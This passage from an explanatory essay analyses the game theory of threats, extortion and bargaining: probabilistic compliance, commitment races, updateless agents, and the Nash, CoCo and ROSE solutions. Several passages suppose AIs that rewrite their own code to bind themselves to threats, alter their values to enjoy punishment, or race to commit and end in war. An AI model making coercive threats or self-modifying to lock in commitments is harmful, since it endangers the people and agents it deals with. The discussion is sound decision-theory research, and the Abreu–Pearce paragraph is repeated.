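The target also loses d whenever it complies, but this matters little when H is large. The expression is the same as the earlier upper limit on the harm an accurate forecaster would inflict, except that the target now chooses the probability. The target can't reduce the expected harm further without making threats profitable.

As before, the expected harm stays below g × t if c rises in proportion to H, but grows without limit if c is fixed. The table shows both cases for a threatener who stands to gain 10. In the first, the threatener's loss from carrying out the threat is a tenth of the harm done, so t is 10. In the second, the loss is always 1.

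| H | c = H/10: highest compliance | c = H/10: expected harm | c = 1: highest compliance | c = 1: expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% | 9.1 | 9.1% | 9.1 |
| 100 | 50% | 50 | 9.1% | 91 |
| 1,000 | 90.9% | 91 | 9.1% | 909 |
| 1,000,000 | 99.99% | just under 100 | 9.1% | about 909,000 |

If the threatener's cost c grows as fast as the threat, the target can give in more often as the threat gets bigger and still keep its expected harm below 100. If c stays at 1, the target can never give in more than about one time in 11, so the policy is close to plain refusal.

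For threats that are expensive to carry out, however, the rule does improve on plain refusal. In the Mechanical Blackmail problem, where p* is about 99.9%, the target can pay almost that often. If the blackmailer mistakenly threatens it anyway, the target expects to lose about $2,000, counting both the payments and the remaining risk of exposure, whereas an agent that always refused would lose $1 million.

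It would also help if the threatener lost k by making the threat. The break-even point would rise to (c + k)/(g + c), and the expected harm would fall to (g − k)H/(g + c). With g = 10, c = 1 and k = 5, the target can give in about 55% of the time, and the expected harm from a threat of a million is about 455,000 instead of 909,000. But the expected harm still grows in proportion to H unless k is at least g.

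### How rare the threats would have to be

These figures are for cases where somebody makes a threat, which Samin expects to be rare. Other agents would see how the target decides, realize that a threat would leave them slightly worse off, and look for a fair arrangement instead.

How reassuring this is depends on how rare threats are. With c at 1 and a harm of a million, the target's overall expected loss is below 10 only if fewer than about one in 91,000 potential threateners goes ahead. As H grows, threats would have to become proportionally rarer, as with plain refusal, but a fixed c gives threateners no reason to make fewer.

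The loss meant to deter threateners may also be tiny. If the target complies 9% of the time, a threatener with c at 1 and g at 10 loses an average of 0.01 per threat. If the threatener slightly overestimated the chance of compliance, the threat would look profitable. If the target always refused, the threatener would lose 1 per threat, a hundred times as much, while the expected harm from each threat would rise only from 910,000 to 1,000,000. So when threats take little effort, the target gains little by sometimes giving in and weakens its deterrent considerably.

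If the threatener loses 100,000 by carrying out the threat, the target doesn't face this dilemma. It can comply 99.9% of the time and still leave the threatener with an average loss of 90. The target's expected harm falls from a million to 1,000.

People who always give in are a bigger problem with threats than with low offers in the ultimatum game. Suppose a threatener can't tell its targets apart, and most of them comply 9% of the time. With c at 1 and g at 10, threatening everybody is worthwhile if just one target in 1,000 always complies. If the others never complied, about one in 11 would have to always comply. In *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, a 2024 discussion of the rule, Yudkowsky mentions that things get "more complicated" for someone who belongs to a partly exploitable population, and leaves that case aside.

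DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, doubts that the other party will adjust to the target's policy. Suppose an agent commits to making a fair demand and to rejecting unfair ones with a probability that rises in proportion to their unfairness. This works if nearly everyone else does the same, or if the others look at the agent's policy and choose their best response. But the agent doesn't choose its own policy as a response to theirs, because it doesn't want to be exploited, and they may reason the same way. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, but he objects to being confident of this on the grounds that others will adjust to such a policy.

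### Threateners who bluff or hide their costs

The break-even calculation assumes that the threatener carries out the threat after every refusal. A bluffer who drops the threat loses nothing, so any chance of compliance makes bluffing profitable. If a target gives in 9% of the time to a demand for 10, each bluff earns 0.9 on average. To discourage bluffers, the target must comply with a probability below k/g, which means never complying if a bluffer loses nothing by bluffing. A target that wants to give in sometimes must therefore be able to tell which threateners have committed to carrying out their threats. This problem doesn't arise in Samin's example because the first driver makes a commitment.

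The target also needs to know what the threatener stands to gain and lose. Samin advises a target that knows neither to refuse. If it has some information, it can give in with a probability low enough to be sure that it isn't encouraging the threat. A target that is uncertain about c therefore has to plan for the lowest plausible value. If c could be anything from 0.01 to 100,000 and g is 10, the highest safe probability is about 0.1%, so the target has to refuse almost every time.

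A less cautious target could also give threateners a reason to exaggerate how much they would lose by carrying out a threat. Suppose a threatener would lose 1 but convinces the target that it would lose 90. The target then thinks it can safely comply just under 90% of the time. The threatener can expect to gain about 8.9 from each threat, instead of the slight loss the target intended.

Repeated offers give the proposer a similar way to exploit the policy. In the comments on Samin's post, one reader imagined a proposer who starts with a very unfair offer and improves it each time the responder says no. If the responder accepts a 9–1 split half the time and otherwise settles for 5–5, the proposer averages 7. Samin answered that the responder should reject all early offers, explain the policy, and use the random choice only for the final offer, with no bargaining afterwards. The reader objected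 that people sometimes improve an offer for good reasons, such as learning something new, and that the responder can't always tell these cases from manipulation.

*Probabilistic Negotiation* describes an employee who tried a version of the rule at work. Before a performance review, they told their boss that they would certainly stay if they got the top rating, but would stay with a probability of 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one, and 50% if the company put them on an improvement plan. They got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed. The boss didn't see the roll. The employee had offered to make the result verifiable with a random number fixed in advance, but the company didn't think this was necessary.

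When the threatened harm is enormous, a target that decides by rolling a die needs some way to bind itself to the result, and to prove that it has done so. If the roll comes up "refuse", the target is about to risk losing a million to save 10, so it has a strong reason to roll again. A threatener who suspects this will expect the target to comply more often than it has announced, and may decide that the threat is worth making after all.

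### When the parties disagree about what is fair

The rule is mainly meant to limit losses when people honestly disagree about what is fair. In *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, Yudkowsky explains that the falling probabilities are not meant to punish greedy opponents. In the ultimatum game the losses are modest. If the proposer sincerely believes a $6–$4 split is fair and the responder believes $5–$5 is, they end up with nothing about one time in six, for an average combined loss of $1.67.

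Disagreements are far more damaging when the threatened harm is vast. Suppose someone sincerely believes the target owes them 10, and can punish non-payment by doing a million of harm while losing only 1 themselves. The target believes it owes nothing, so under the rule it pays about 9% of the time. If the other party follows through, perhaps because it doesn't want to reward people who don't pay their debts, a dispute over 10 has a 91% chance of causing a loss of a million. If the other party would lose 100,000 by punishing the target, the chance would be about one in 10,000.

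A commenter on Samin's post worried that real negotiations have so many possible outcomes that people who never revise their ideas of fairness might do almost as badly as if they never gave in. The children in *planecrash* do learn to agree, rejecting fewer offers over time. But an agent that revises its idea of fairness whenever others reject its offers may be exploitable again. Samin thinks revising suits children playing with each other, but adults dealing with aliens probably shouldn't do it, especially not in a way that favours one side.

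People can disagree about whether something is a threat. One reader pointed out that applying the rule to a lender's warning to pay the mortgage or lose the house would get a borrower into trouble. Samin agreed that this isn't a threat, because repossessing the house is in the lender's interest whatever effect the warning has.

Harder cases come up in politics. In 2024 some Muslim voters in Michigan backed Donald Trump to punish the Democrats for supporting Israel, although they understood that he supported it even more. Yudkowsky thought this looked like a threat, since it would hurt the voters too if the Democratic candidate, Kamala Harris, didn't respond. He suggested they could instead vote for her with a probability that depended on how much she offered them. But this requires a view of their fair share, and he proposed one only as a rough guess. He also conceded that defining a threat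 relative to a fair outcome is "not theoretically solid", and that nobody has derived even the ultimatum rule from first principles. *Cooperative Oracles* formalises the 2013 proposal by giving each player a "fair set", the outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited. Each player brings its own fair set, so the definition doesn't specify what they should do if their sets differ.

An agent with little to lose may not want to use such a procedure. DiGiovanni considers two AIs, Friendly and Clippy, who could adopt Yudkowsky's 2013 scheme and make a series of concessions, each leaving both slightly worse off. Clippy doesn't mind conflict very much and is confident that Friendly will back down without the scheme. It refuses to take part because it expects that, under the scheme, Friendly would no longer fear a disastrous fight and would demand more. Friendly could promise not to raise its demands,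 but it would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out.

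## Threateners who commit first or come to want the punishment

The arguments for refusing threats, whether always or with a chosen probability, assume that the threatener predicts what the target will do and picks the best response. But a threatener could instead commit first and leave the target to adjust. It could also stop minding carrying out the punishment, so that it would no longer regret a refusal.

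### The Baron and the Countess

Stuart Armstrong's *The Blackmail Equation* (2010) describes a model of blackmail that Yudkowsky had presented at a workshop. The Countess of Rectitude has had an affair with Baron Chastity. He can reveal it or stay silent, and she can pay him or not. If he reveals it, each of them loses 100, while a payment moves 10 from her to him. In the extortion game's terms, g and d are 10, c and H are 100, and the break-even compliance probability p* is about 91%. The threat ought to be easy to deter, because the Baron would lose so much by carrying it out.

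Armstrong gives the Baron four tactics. For each tactic, the Baron works out what the Countess would do if she treated it as fixed.

| Baron's tactic | If she pays | If she doesn't pay | Her best reply | Baron gets | Countess gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-blackmail | Reveal | Stay silent | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
| Blabbermouth | Reveal | Reveal | Don't pay | −100 | −100 |
| Not-a-word | Stay silent | Stay silent | Don't pay | 0 | 0 |
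| Blackmail | Stay silent | Reveal | Pay | 10 | −10 |

The Baron chooses blackmail and the Countess pays. Since he never has to carry out the threat, it doesn't matter how much he would lose by doing so. Armstrong remarks that the Baron could also promise to burn down his palace and boil himself in tar, and the outcome would be the same unless the promise weakened his commitment.

This happens because the Countess adjusts to the Baron. He compares her replies to each of his tactics, while she can only pay or not pay. Armstrong calls the Baron's position a "superior epistemic vantage". If the Countess had it instead, the same payoffs would protect her. She could adopt a rule of never paying, and a Baron who took that rule as fixed would get −100 from blackmail and 0 from silence. They can't both have it. If he is bound to reveal the affair unless she pays, and she is bound never to pay, they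 each lose 100. (Yudkowsky objected to an early version of Armstrong's account. The model showed that the Baron could blackmail a Countess designed in a particular way, he said, and not that she could never escape.)

Armstrong then had the couple play a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. From his better position, the Baron does best by promising to copy whatever the Countess does. She cooperates and they get 3 each, which is more than the 1 each that standard game theory predicts. Armstrong then gave each of them a nuclear bomb, and the Baron now promises to defect if she cooperates and to blow them both up if she does anything else. She cooperates, so he gets 5 and she gets nothing. An explosion would be an infinite loss for both of them, so a target who does all the adjusting isn't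 protected even when the threatener would lose infinitely much by carrying out the threat.

### The same reasoning for both sides

Samin had argued that threatening an agent that follows his rule is never a good idea. In a comment on his post, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies how to prevent harmful conflict involving AI systems, replied that threateners can reason the same way targets do. A target has a reason to refuse no matter what the threatener does, because a threatener who adapts will leave it alone. But a threatener has an equally good reason to threaten no matter what the target does, because a target who adapts will give in.

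| | Target adapts | Target always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Threatener adapts | Nothing settled | No threat: both get 0 |
| Threatener always threatens and follows through | Threatener gets g, target loses d | Threatener loses c, target loses H |

In another discussion, a commenter imagined the two parties as computer programs called the crime boss and the mayor. If each program runs the other before answering, neither finishes. The commenter argued that no abstract solution could favour the mayor, because swapping the labels "blackmail" and "refuse to pay" would make the same solution favour the boss.

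The researcher accepts that other facts could break the tie. For example, targets could cooperate with each other, which would help them hold out. Some facts may favour threateners, probably including how much each side loses if neither gives way.

### Racing to commit

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, describes what might happen if both sides understand the advantage of committing first. He considers agents that choose actions purely for their expected consequences and ignore how the situation arose. He calls them bullies because they will threaten anyone who might give in and won't retaliate, and cowards because they conform to whatever incentives others have set up. Such an agent wants to commit itself before it learns what others have committed to.

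Which agent commits first depends on what each knows when it commits, not on clock time. An agent loses the race if it learns about the other's commitment before making its own, so it can lose by thinking about its opponent for too long. This gives agents a reason to commit while they still know very little. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, two AIs each resolve to punish bullies heavily, but they use slightly different formulas for a fair deal, so each regards some of the other's reasonable requests as bullying. When they meet many years later, they end up in an all-out war.

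People seldom fight like this, but *The Commitment Races problem* gives several reasons why AIs might. An AI could make a lifelong commitment by altering its code. Kokotajlo illustrates this with a friend who, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. He asks the reader to imagine that she could have bound herself to do it. Some AIs might also be harder to retaliate against than people are, so they would risk less by making threats. Kokotajlo is not certain that commitment races will be a big problem.

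Committing early is much more attractive to a threatener who would lose little by carrying out the threat. Suppose neither side knows whether the other has already bound itself. A threatener who commits gains g if the target is still free to adapt and loses c if it isn't. Committing is worthwhile if the chance that the target is still free is above p*, which is only about 0.1% when g is 10 and c is 0.01.

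The target has a harder decision. If it binds itself to refuse, it loses H when the threatener has already committed and nothing otherwise. If staying free would mean attracting a threat and losing d, binding itself is better only when the chance that the threatener has already committed is below d/H, Ellsberg's critical risk. This is 0.001% when d is 10 and H is a million. The threatener can commit on the slightest hope of being first, but the target has to be 99.999% sure that the threatener hasn't committed. In Chicken, where both drivers lose 100 in a crash, each would need the same confidence as the other. When threats are easy to make, the two sides still face the same logical problem, but the target has far more to lose from a mistake.

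### Whether updateless agents would race

Some people expect sophisticated agents to avoid such races by being updateless. Such agents would not need to rush into a commitment, because they could always act as if they had made the best one. Martín Soto disputes this in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024).

Soto's argument starts from the game of Chicken. A driver who watches the other car and swerves if it keeps coming will never crash, but anyone who knows this will drive straight at him. He can prevent this by ignoring the other car, but then he may crash. Soto thinks every agent faces some version of this choice between using information and being hard to exploit. Guessing what the other driver will do already uses information, so an agent that vaguely expects others to back down may decide to commit before it thinks any further.

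Being updateless doesn't remove the choice. An updateless agent picks the policy that looks best by its prior, the beliefs it starts from. If two such agents play Chicken and both start out thinking that most others will swerve, they may both commit to driving straight. DiGiovanni similarly argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* that two updateless agents who refuse to let their demands depend on each other's are playing Chicken with simultaneous moves.

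Yudkowsky replied to Soto that a rational agent should never be afraid of information. An updateless agent can learn anything, because it reacts to the news as its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed that it can learn, but asked whether its actions should depend on what it learns. The agent has to decide that from its prior, before it knows whether the dependence will help it or let others exploit it. Agents with different priors may decide differently and so fail to coordinate.

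Soto argues that very intelligent agents would not necessarily find a way around this, because some tasks get harder as the agent gets better. A program that improves at Go becomes more likely to beat people, but no more likely to beat a copy of itself. Smarter agents may likewise find better ways both to cooperate and to cheat. DiGiovanni adds that two agents with the same decision theory could still reason differently about bargaining, because they had different evidence or had learned from different opponents.

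Soto does mention one reason why reckless commitment might die out. An agent that stakes everything on its prior may not last long, just as gamblers who bet too much go broke. This is more reassuring for games like Chicken, where a crash ruins both drivers, than for cheap threats, because a threatener that loses a cent each time it is wrong can be wrong very often and still keep going.

Another approach is to make failed commitments less destructive. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) describes two agents who each claim a share of a pie before seeing the other's claim. If both claim 51%, each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a point for every point its own share falls below 51%. They end up with 47% each, so a small overlap wastes only 6% of the pie. But both sides have to adopt penalties proportional to the overlap.

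The post also argued that agents could avoid races by refusing to look at each other until they had committed. Within days, its author found a potentially fatal flaw. An agent might do better by adding an exception for opponents who had become "rocks with ultimatums" before they could have known about the exception. Yielding to them wouldn't encourage them, because the exception couldn't have influenced their decision. But if agents made this exception, becoming a rock would sometimes be a winning strategy.

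### Stones and boulders

Samin had advised treating a stone with "Threat" written on it exactly like any other threatener, even if the stone's behaviour doesn't seem to depend on the target's. One reader objected that a driver would obviously swerve for a boulder rolling towards the car, or for an animal too stupid to predict what the driver will do. If targets gave way in such cases, agents would have a reason to make themselves look like part of nature, or to avoid thinking about other people's decisions.

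Samin answered that he used "stone" to mean a player with rigid behaviour and known payoffs. A driver should swerve for a natural boulder, because holding firm wouldn't lead to fewer boulders. But the driver shouldn't swerve for a boulder that someone created because they expected drivers to swerve, even if its creator never thought about this particular driver.

Another reader observed that instead of becoming a boulder, a threatener can send one, in the form of a representative with no authority to negotiate. The reader thought that companies often do this with customer service staff. The target is then really dealing with whoever sent the representative. A commenter on the 2025 post made a similar point about agents who turn themselves into rocks. Refusing a rock punishes the earlier decision to become one, so it doesn't matter that the rock can't decide anything now.

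This is a good answer if the target can find out where the boulder came from. Suppose it can't, and that it meets n natural boulders a year. If it always swerves, it also attracts m planted ones, and it loses d each time. If it never swerves, nobody bothers to plant any, but each natural boulder does it harm H. Refusing is better only if nH is less than (n + m)d, which means that

m/n > H/d − 1.

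The disguise works better as the harm grows. With d at 10, there would have to be more than 99 planted boulders for every natural one if H is 1,000, and more than 99,999 if H is a million.

The commenter expected this trick to undermine itself, because people will suspect every rock once most rocks are disguised threats. That may be true, but a target facing a loss of a million should keep swerving until the fakes outnumber the real boulders by almost 100,000 to one. At that ratio, it loses a million by swerving for each real boulder it avoids.

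In practice, a threat disguised as a natural hazard is easier to detect if the threatener wants money, because a natural rockfall doesn't come with a demand for payment and somebody has to collect the money. The disguise is more convincing if the threatener benefits directly from what the target does to protect itself. For example, someone who wants a driver off the road can simply start a rockfall, without demanding anything.

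### Coming to want the punishment

If the threatener loses nothing by carrying out the threat, p* is zero. Threatening a target who always refuses is then pointless, but it does the threatener no harm. If the threatener enjoys the punishment, it gains even when the target refuses, so it benefits from making the threat whatever the target's policy is. This is no longer a threat under the definition used so far, because the threatener would want to do the harm anyway.

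That is why Samin didn't count a lender's warning of repossession as a threat, provided nobody had shaped the lender's preferences in order to influence the borrower. Such a condition might be needed because, as a commenter on Vladimir Nesov's *Unpacking the Concept of “Blackmail”* (2010) had pointed out, if people give in to someone who really wants to hurt them, a player has a reason to make itself sadistic so that its threats look like offers. The commenter suggested that the target could assume nobody would do this unless they expected targets to respond to incentives.

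An agent that would lose c by punishing the target might consider altering itself to enjoy the punishment. By its present values, it would still lose c if the target refused, so a policy of refusing altered agents can deter it just as refusing ordinary threats would. But the deterrent is weak when c is 0.01. If the agent alters itself anyway, it will carry out the punishment gladly, and it may want to keep punishing people after they comply.

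The target would also need to know the agent's history. Two agents might enjoy the same punishment equally, one because it was always like that and the other because it changed itself to make money. Refusing may deter others only in the second case. The target may not be able to trust records of that history, since an agent that can rewrite its preferences can probably rewrite its records too.

Ordinary people can come to want a punishment without planning to, because they get angry. *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025) analyses a game in which the first player can either settle for $7 and leave $13 for the second, or grab more. If the first player grabs, the second can accept $3 and let the first keep $17, or punish so that both get nothing. A second player who cared only about money would accept the $3.

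In the model, the second player's frustration is the gap between what they expected and the most they can still get. The player values an outcome at their own money minus θ × frustration × the other player's money, where θ measures how strongly frustration makes them want to hurt the other player. A player who expected $13 and can now get at most $3 has a frustration of 10. Accepting the $3 leaves the other player with $17, so it is worth 3 − 170θ. Punishing is worth 0, so the player punishes if θ is above about 0.018. A player who expected only $3 isn't frustrated and accepts it.

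Making a threat can therefore make it credible. A second player who threatens to punish a grab, and thinks the first player believes the threat, will expect $13 and be angry if they don't get it. Dufwenberg and colleagues tested this by letting some players send messages before the game. Threats changed what people expected, led to more punishment, and deterred the first player from grabbing. In the model, cheaper punishment also takes less anger. If punishing cost the second player $8 instead of $3, with the first player choosing between $2 and $12, θ would have to be above 0.067, nearly four times as high.

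Reputation, like enjoyment, can give a threatener a reason to carry out a threat. In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Baumann notes that members of the mafia may gain respect by following through, and that doing so makes their later threats more believable. A threatener who takes no pleasure in the harm could then lose nothing overall, or even gain, by following through. Baumann expects that following through would hurt a threatener's reputation in most cases, though he says this is far from clear.

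### Telling threats from trade

A policy of refusing threats needs a way to recognise them. Nesov's first attempt compares outcomes with a default, roughly what happens if the other party does nothing. A blackmailer gives the target two options that are both worse than the default, whereas trade leaves both parties better off than the default. Without some such distinction, refraining from blowing up a person's car would seem to benefit them.

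Nesov wasn't satisfied with this, because the default is no longer possible once a threat has arrived, and it is unclear why an impossible outcome should matter. The default can also depend on moral expectations. Someone who demands $1,000 to rescue a drowning child seems to be an extortionist, although doing nothing would leave the child to drown. When firefighters strike, the city and the union may each accuse the other of endangering people. Nesov suspected that people call a case "blackmail" when they have already decided by intuition not to cooperate, rather than because the case has some simple property.

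One commenter suggested asking what the other party would do if it thought the target couldn't respond to incentives. A threatener would go away, but a lender would still take the house. Nesov objected that such a target isn't well defined. Another commenter looked at what each response encourages. Paying a blackmailer encourages people to dig up secrets, while buying from a merchant encourages merchants to stock what the buyer wants. A target would like threateners to choose someone else and merchants to choose it. This test fits the case for refusing better than the default does, because that case is about what a policy encourages.

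Some cases are still hard to classify. In a later story by Armstrong, the Countess owns one of a pair of winged sandals. The Baron has no use for the other, but he sets out to buy it so that he can sell it to her at an inflated price. She would rather buy it herself. His plan makes sense only as a way of getting money out of her, but many people would just call it sharp dealing.

A promise to reward one party can work as a threat to another. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) studies an extortioner who demands a fee from one player and otherwise pays another player to act against that player's interests. Suppose a shop would lose $30 if its rival cut prices, and the rival would lose $5 by doing so. An outsider binds itself to pay the rival $6 for cutting prices unless the shop pays the outsider $20. The shop is better off paying. The cost of carrying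 out the threat depends on how much the rival needs to be paid, not on how much the shop would lose. The threat is therefore cheap whenever the third party is nearly indifferent between its options. If cutting prices would lose the rival only a cent, the outsider could offer it two cents, even if the shop stood to lose a million dollars.

### Refusing threats while issuing deterrents

Armstrong gave the Countess a brother, the Archduke of Respectability, who warns the Baron that he will shoot him if the Baron blackmails her. This looks like a deterrent, but it is also a conditional promise to do harm that the Archduke would otherwise not want to do. If the Baron refuses all threats, he should ignore this one too.

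A commenter discussing Yudkowsky's fiction noticed the same tension there. Yudkowsky approves of ignoring threats but also of making commitments that deter bad behaviour, and each side in a dispute can describe its own commitment as a deterrent. The commenter doubted that morality could settle the matter, because decision theory is supposed to work for agents with any values.

*Credible Commitments*, a set of lecture notes on international relations, draws a more practical distinction between deterring an action and compelling one. A government that wants to deter an attack can set up a tripwire and wait indefinitely, leaving the next move to its opponent. Compelling an opponent to act differs in timing, in who takes the initiative and in how each side monitors the other. But the distinction still requires agreement about the starting point. A state that demands the return of land it lost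 last year may think it is deterring theft, while the present owner sees a demand backed by force.

An agent that ignored deterrents as well as threats would be dangerous to live with. Samin thinks the threat of prison wouldn't work on smarter agents if its only purpose were to influence them. One reader answered that a state has an interest in punishing offenders anyway, to discourage others. If the agent takes the state's warning seriously for that reason, a blackmailer can claim that he too punishes refusers to discourage others, but if it doesn't, nobody can deter it from committing crimes. Disagreement about this is particularly dangerous when harm is easy to inflict, because a party that sincerely believes it is punishing a bully has little to lose by making the punishment enormous.

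### How far the formal theory has got

One reader commenting on Samin's post asked whether anyone could formalize logical decision theory, the family that includes functional decision theory, and derive his results from it. Another remembered Yudkowsky saying about a year earlier that this was an open problem.

Research since then has made more progress on cooperation than on threats. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) defines "embedded equilibria" for agents that treat their similarity to others as evidence about what those others will do. It proves that these agents come close to such an equilibrium if their initial beliefs don't rule out the truth. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) considers a game in which people submit strategies that are visible to each other. It applies functional decision theory by supposing that all the altruists reason alike and so choose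 together. The altruists conclude that they should be altruistic only under certain conditions, whether they choose together or separately.

These results are advances, but similarity helps most when the agents face the same decision. A threatener and its target might reason identically and each conclude that the other should back down. Being able to inspect each other may not help either. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites earlier findings that agents who can simulate each other may end up worse off, because simulation makes new threats possible.

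*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) covers games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's. If two players have non-random strategies and neither would gain by switching alone, those strategies are still an equilibrium when the players submit programs. The extortion game has at least two such equilibria. In one, the target always refuses and the threatener leaves it alone, and in the other, the threatener always punishes refusal and the target always gives in.

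## Bargaining when one side holds a free button that destroys value

When the extortion game has more than one equilibrium, bargaining theorists try to identify a single outcome that both sides ought to accept. In their classic solutions, players get a better deal if they can hurt the other side, and the best deal if they lose nothing by doing so. Suppose the threatener has a button that destroys value for the target, and loses nothing by getting or pressing it, so c and k are both zero.

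### How Nash's threats pay

John Nash's original theory of bargaining, from 1950, starts from a disagreement point, which is what each party gets if bargaining fails. Call these payoffs z₁ and z₂. The parties should settle on the feasible outcome that maximises

(u₁ − z₁)(u₂ − z₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are what they end up with. If they can pay each other money, this means choosing the outcome with the highest total, M, and splitting the gain over disagreement equally.

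Nash (1953), in *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, let the players choose the disagreement point themselves. Each player first commits to a threat, which they will carry out if bargaining fails. They then bargain as before, starting from the point that the two threats create. If money can change hands, player 1 ends up with

M/2 + (z₁ − z₂)/2.

A player's disagreement payoff is what they get if no deal is reached. Each player chooses the threat that makes their own disagreement payoff minus the other player's as large as possible. Lowering the other player's payoff by a dollar therefore helps exactly as much as raising one's own by a dollar.

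Suppose Bob is the threatener and Alice can do nothing except pay him. Bob can build a wall, which is worth 40 to him and nothing to Alice, or plant an orchard, which is worth 30 to him and 60 to her. He threatens to build the wall, so the disagreement point is 40 for Bob and 0 for Alice. The orchard is worth 90 in total, 50 more than the wall. They split this gain equally, so Bob ends up with 65 and Alice with 25. Bob plants the orchard, and Alice pays him 35.

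Now Bob has a free button that destroys 100 of Alice's value. He threatens to build the wall and press the button, leaving her with −100 and himself with 40. They gain 150 by avoiding this, or 75 each, so Bob gets 115 and Alice gets −25. She has to pay him 85, which leaves her worse off than if he had built the wall and not pressed the button.

A button that destroys H in value adds H/2 to Bob's share. If pressing it would cost him c, it adds (H − c)/2 instead, so he gains from having it whenever H is greater than c. This is Baumann's condition that the threat ratio t should be above 1. In the extortion game, the target's expected loss stayed bounded when the cost rose in proportion to the harm, but here a proportional cost doesn't bound the loss. If pressing the button costs Bob a twentieth of the damage, he still gains 47.5 cents for every extra dollar of harm he can threaten. The players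 in Nash's model always reach an agreement, so Bob never has to press the button.

### The CoCo value

Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited*, reach the same division by splitting a game into a cooperative part and a competitive part. If a result gives the players A and B, each gets (A + B)/2 in the cooperative part, where their interests are identical. In the competitive part, the first player gets (A − B)/2 and the second gets (B − A)/2, so one player's gain is the other's loss. Each player's cooperative-competitive (CoCo) value is the best result of the cooperative part plus what that player can guarantee in the competitive part. *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* (2011) explains that this split is unique and that a computer can find the value efficiently.

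The threats can be ordinary. In Kalai and Kalai's example, two hot-dog vendors choose between an airport with 40 customers and a beach with 100. One makes $1 per hot dog and the other makes $2. If they go to the same place, they split the customers equally. They earn the most, $240 in total, when the $2 vendor takes the beach and the $1 vendor takes the airport. Each threatens to compete at the beach, where the $1 vendor would make $50 and the $2 vendor $100. Splitting the remaining $90 equally gives the $1 vendor $95 and the $2 vendor $145, so the $2 vendor pays the other $55 to have the beach to itself.

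Kalai and Kalai offer the value as advice to an arbitrator, or to players who want to settle a dispute without one. They prove that no other rule meets six conditions:

- The players achieve the highest possible total.
- Adding a constant to a player's payoffs adds the same constant to that player's share.
- Having more actions to choose from never reduces a player's share.
- A player who does better than the other in every outcome gets at least as large a share.
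- A new action that only mixes existing ones changes nothing.
- Having more information never reduces a player's share.

The harmless-sounding condition that having more actions can't reduce a player's share is a large part of why Alice must give Bob more because of his button. Suppose she gains an extra option that gives her −25 and Bob 115, whatever he does. Her share can't fall, and the total is still 90, so Bob's share can't rise. Now take away all of Bob's actions except building the wall and pressing the button. Having fewer options can't increase his share either. The two remaining outcomes give Alice −100 and Bob 40, or Alice −25 and Bob 115. Bob is ahead by 140 in both, so his share must be 140 larger than hers, and with a total of 90 he must get 115. Neither change could have increased his share, so it must have been at least 115 to begin with.

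### Whether real bargainers would pay

Nash assumed that players could bind themselves to their threats. Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games With Contracts*, got the same payoffs without that assumption. Their players interact repeatedly and can sign an enforceable contract at any time. Each player has a small chance of being a stubborn type who follows a fixed strategy, and an ordinary player can pretend to be one.

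Abreu and Pearce (2007), in *Bargaining, Reputation, and Equilibrium Selection in Repeated Games With Contracts*, study repeated bargaining in which each player has a small chance of being committed to a preset strategy. They find that as this chance approaches zero, a player can guarantee almost all of the share predicted by Nash's theory of bargaining with threats. The player does this by demanding that share in every period, accepting nothing less, and carrying out Nash's recommended threat until the other side gives in. *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats* (Abreu and Pearce, 2015) argues that enforcing threats is much less of a problem in a repeated game with contracts than in Nash's original game.

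This result seriously challenges the view that rational targets would ignore the button. But it concerns players who have a small chance of being stubborn and otherwise choose the best response. It does not cover a target that others can already recognise as a refuser.

Rewarding threats also gives people a reason to build weapons. Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2002), in *Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict*, model two agents who divide their resources between guns and production before bargaining over some land. If they equally split the gain from avoiding a fight, buying guns makes both agents poorer but strengthens the buyer's claim. If each agent instead gives up the same amount from the most it could hope for, guns strengthen its position only indirectly. The agents then buy fewer guns, and both are better off if they are similar enough.

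Switching to that rule wouldn't help Alice, though. In Anbarci and colleagues' model, each additional piece of land is worth less to whoever receives it. But when value passes between the players dollar for dollar, the two rules give the same division, so Bob still gets 115.

### A share that ignores the button

In 2022 Diffractor, a pseudonymous writer on LessWrong, proposed the ROSE value as an alternative to the CoCo value. Diffractor objected that under the CoCo value, players can gain a great deal by inventing more effective ways to hurt everyone else.

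In the simple case where only Bob can act, Alice works out what he would get by doing whatever suits him best. She then pays him just enough to choose the action with the highest total instead. Bob can get 40 from the wall, so she pays him 10 to plant the orchard, plus a cent to make it worth his while. Leaving out the cent, Bob gets 40 and Alice gets 50. In general,

Bob's share = the most he can get for himself,

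Alice's share = the highest total − Bob's share.

A button that only hurts Alice changes neither quantity. Bob can't get more than 40 for himself by pressing it, and he can still produce a total of 90 by leaving it alone.

| Harm the free button can do | CoCo: Bob | CoCo: Alice | ROSE: Bob | ROSE: Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No button | 65 | 25 | 40 | 50 |
| 100 | 115 | −25 | 40 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 565 | −475 | 40 | 50 |
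| 1,000,000 | 500,065 | −499,975 | 40 | 50 |

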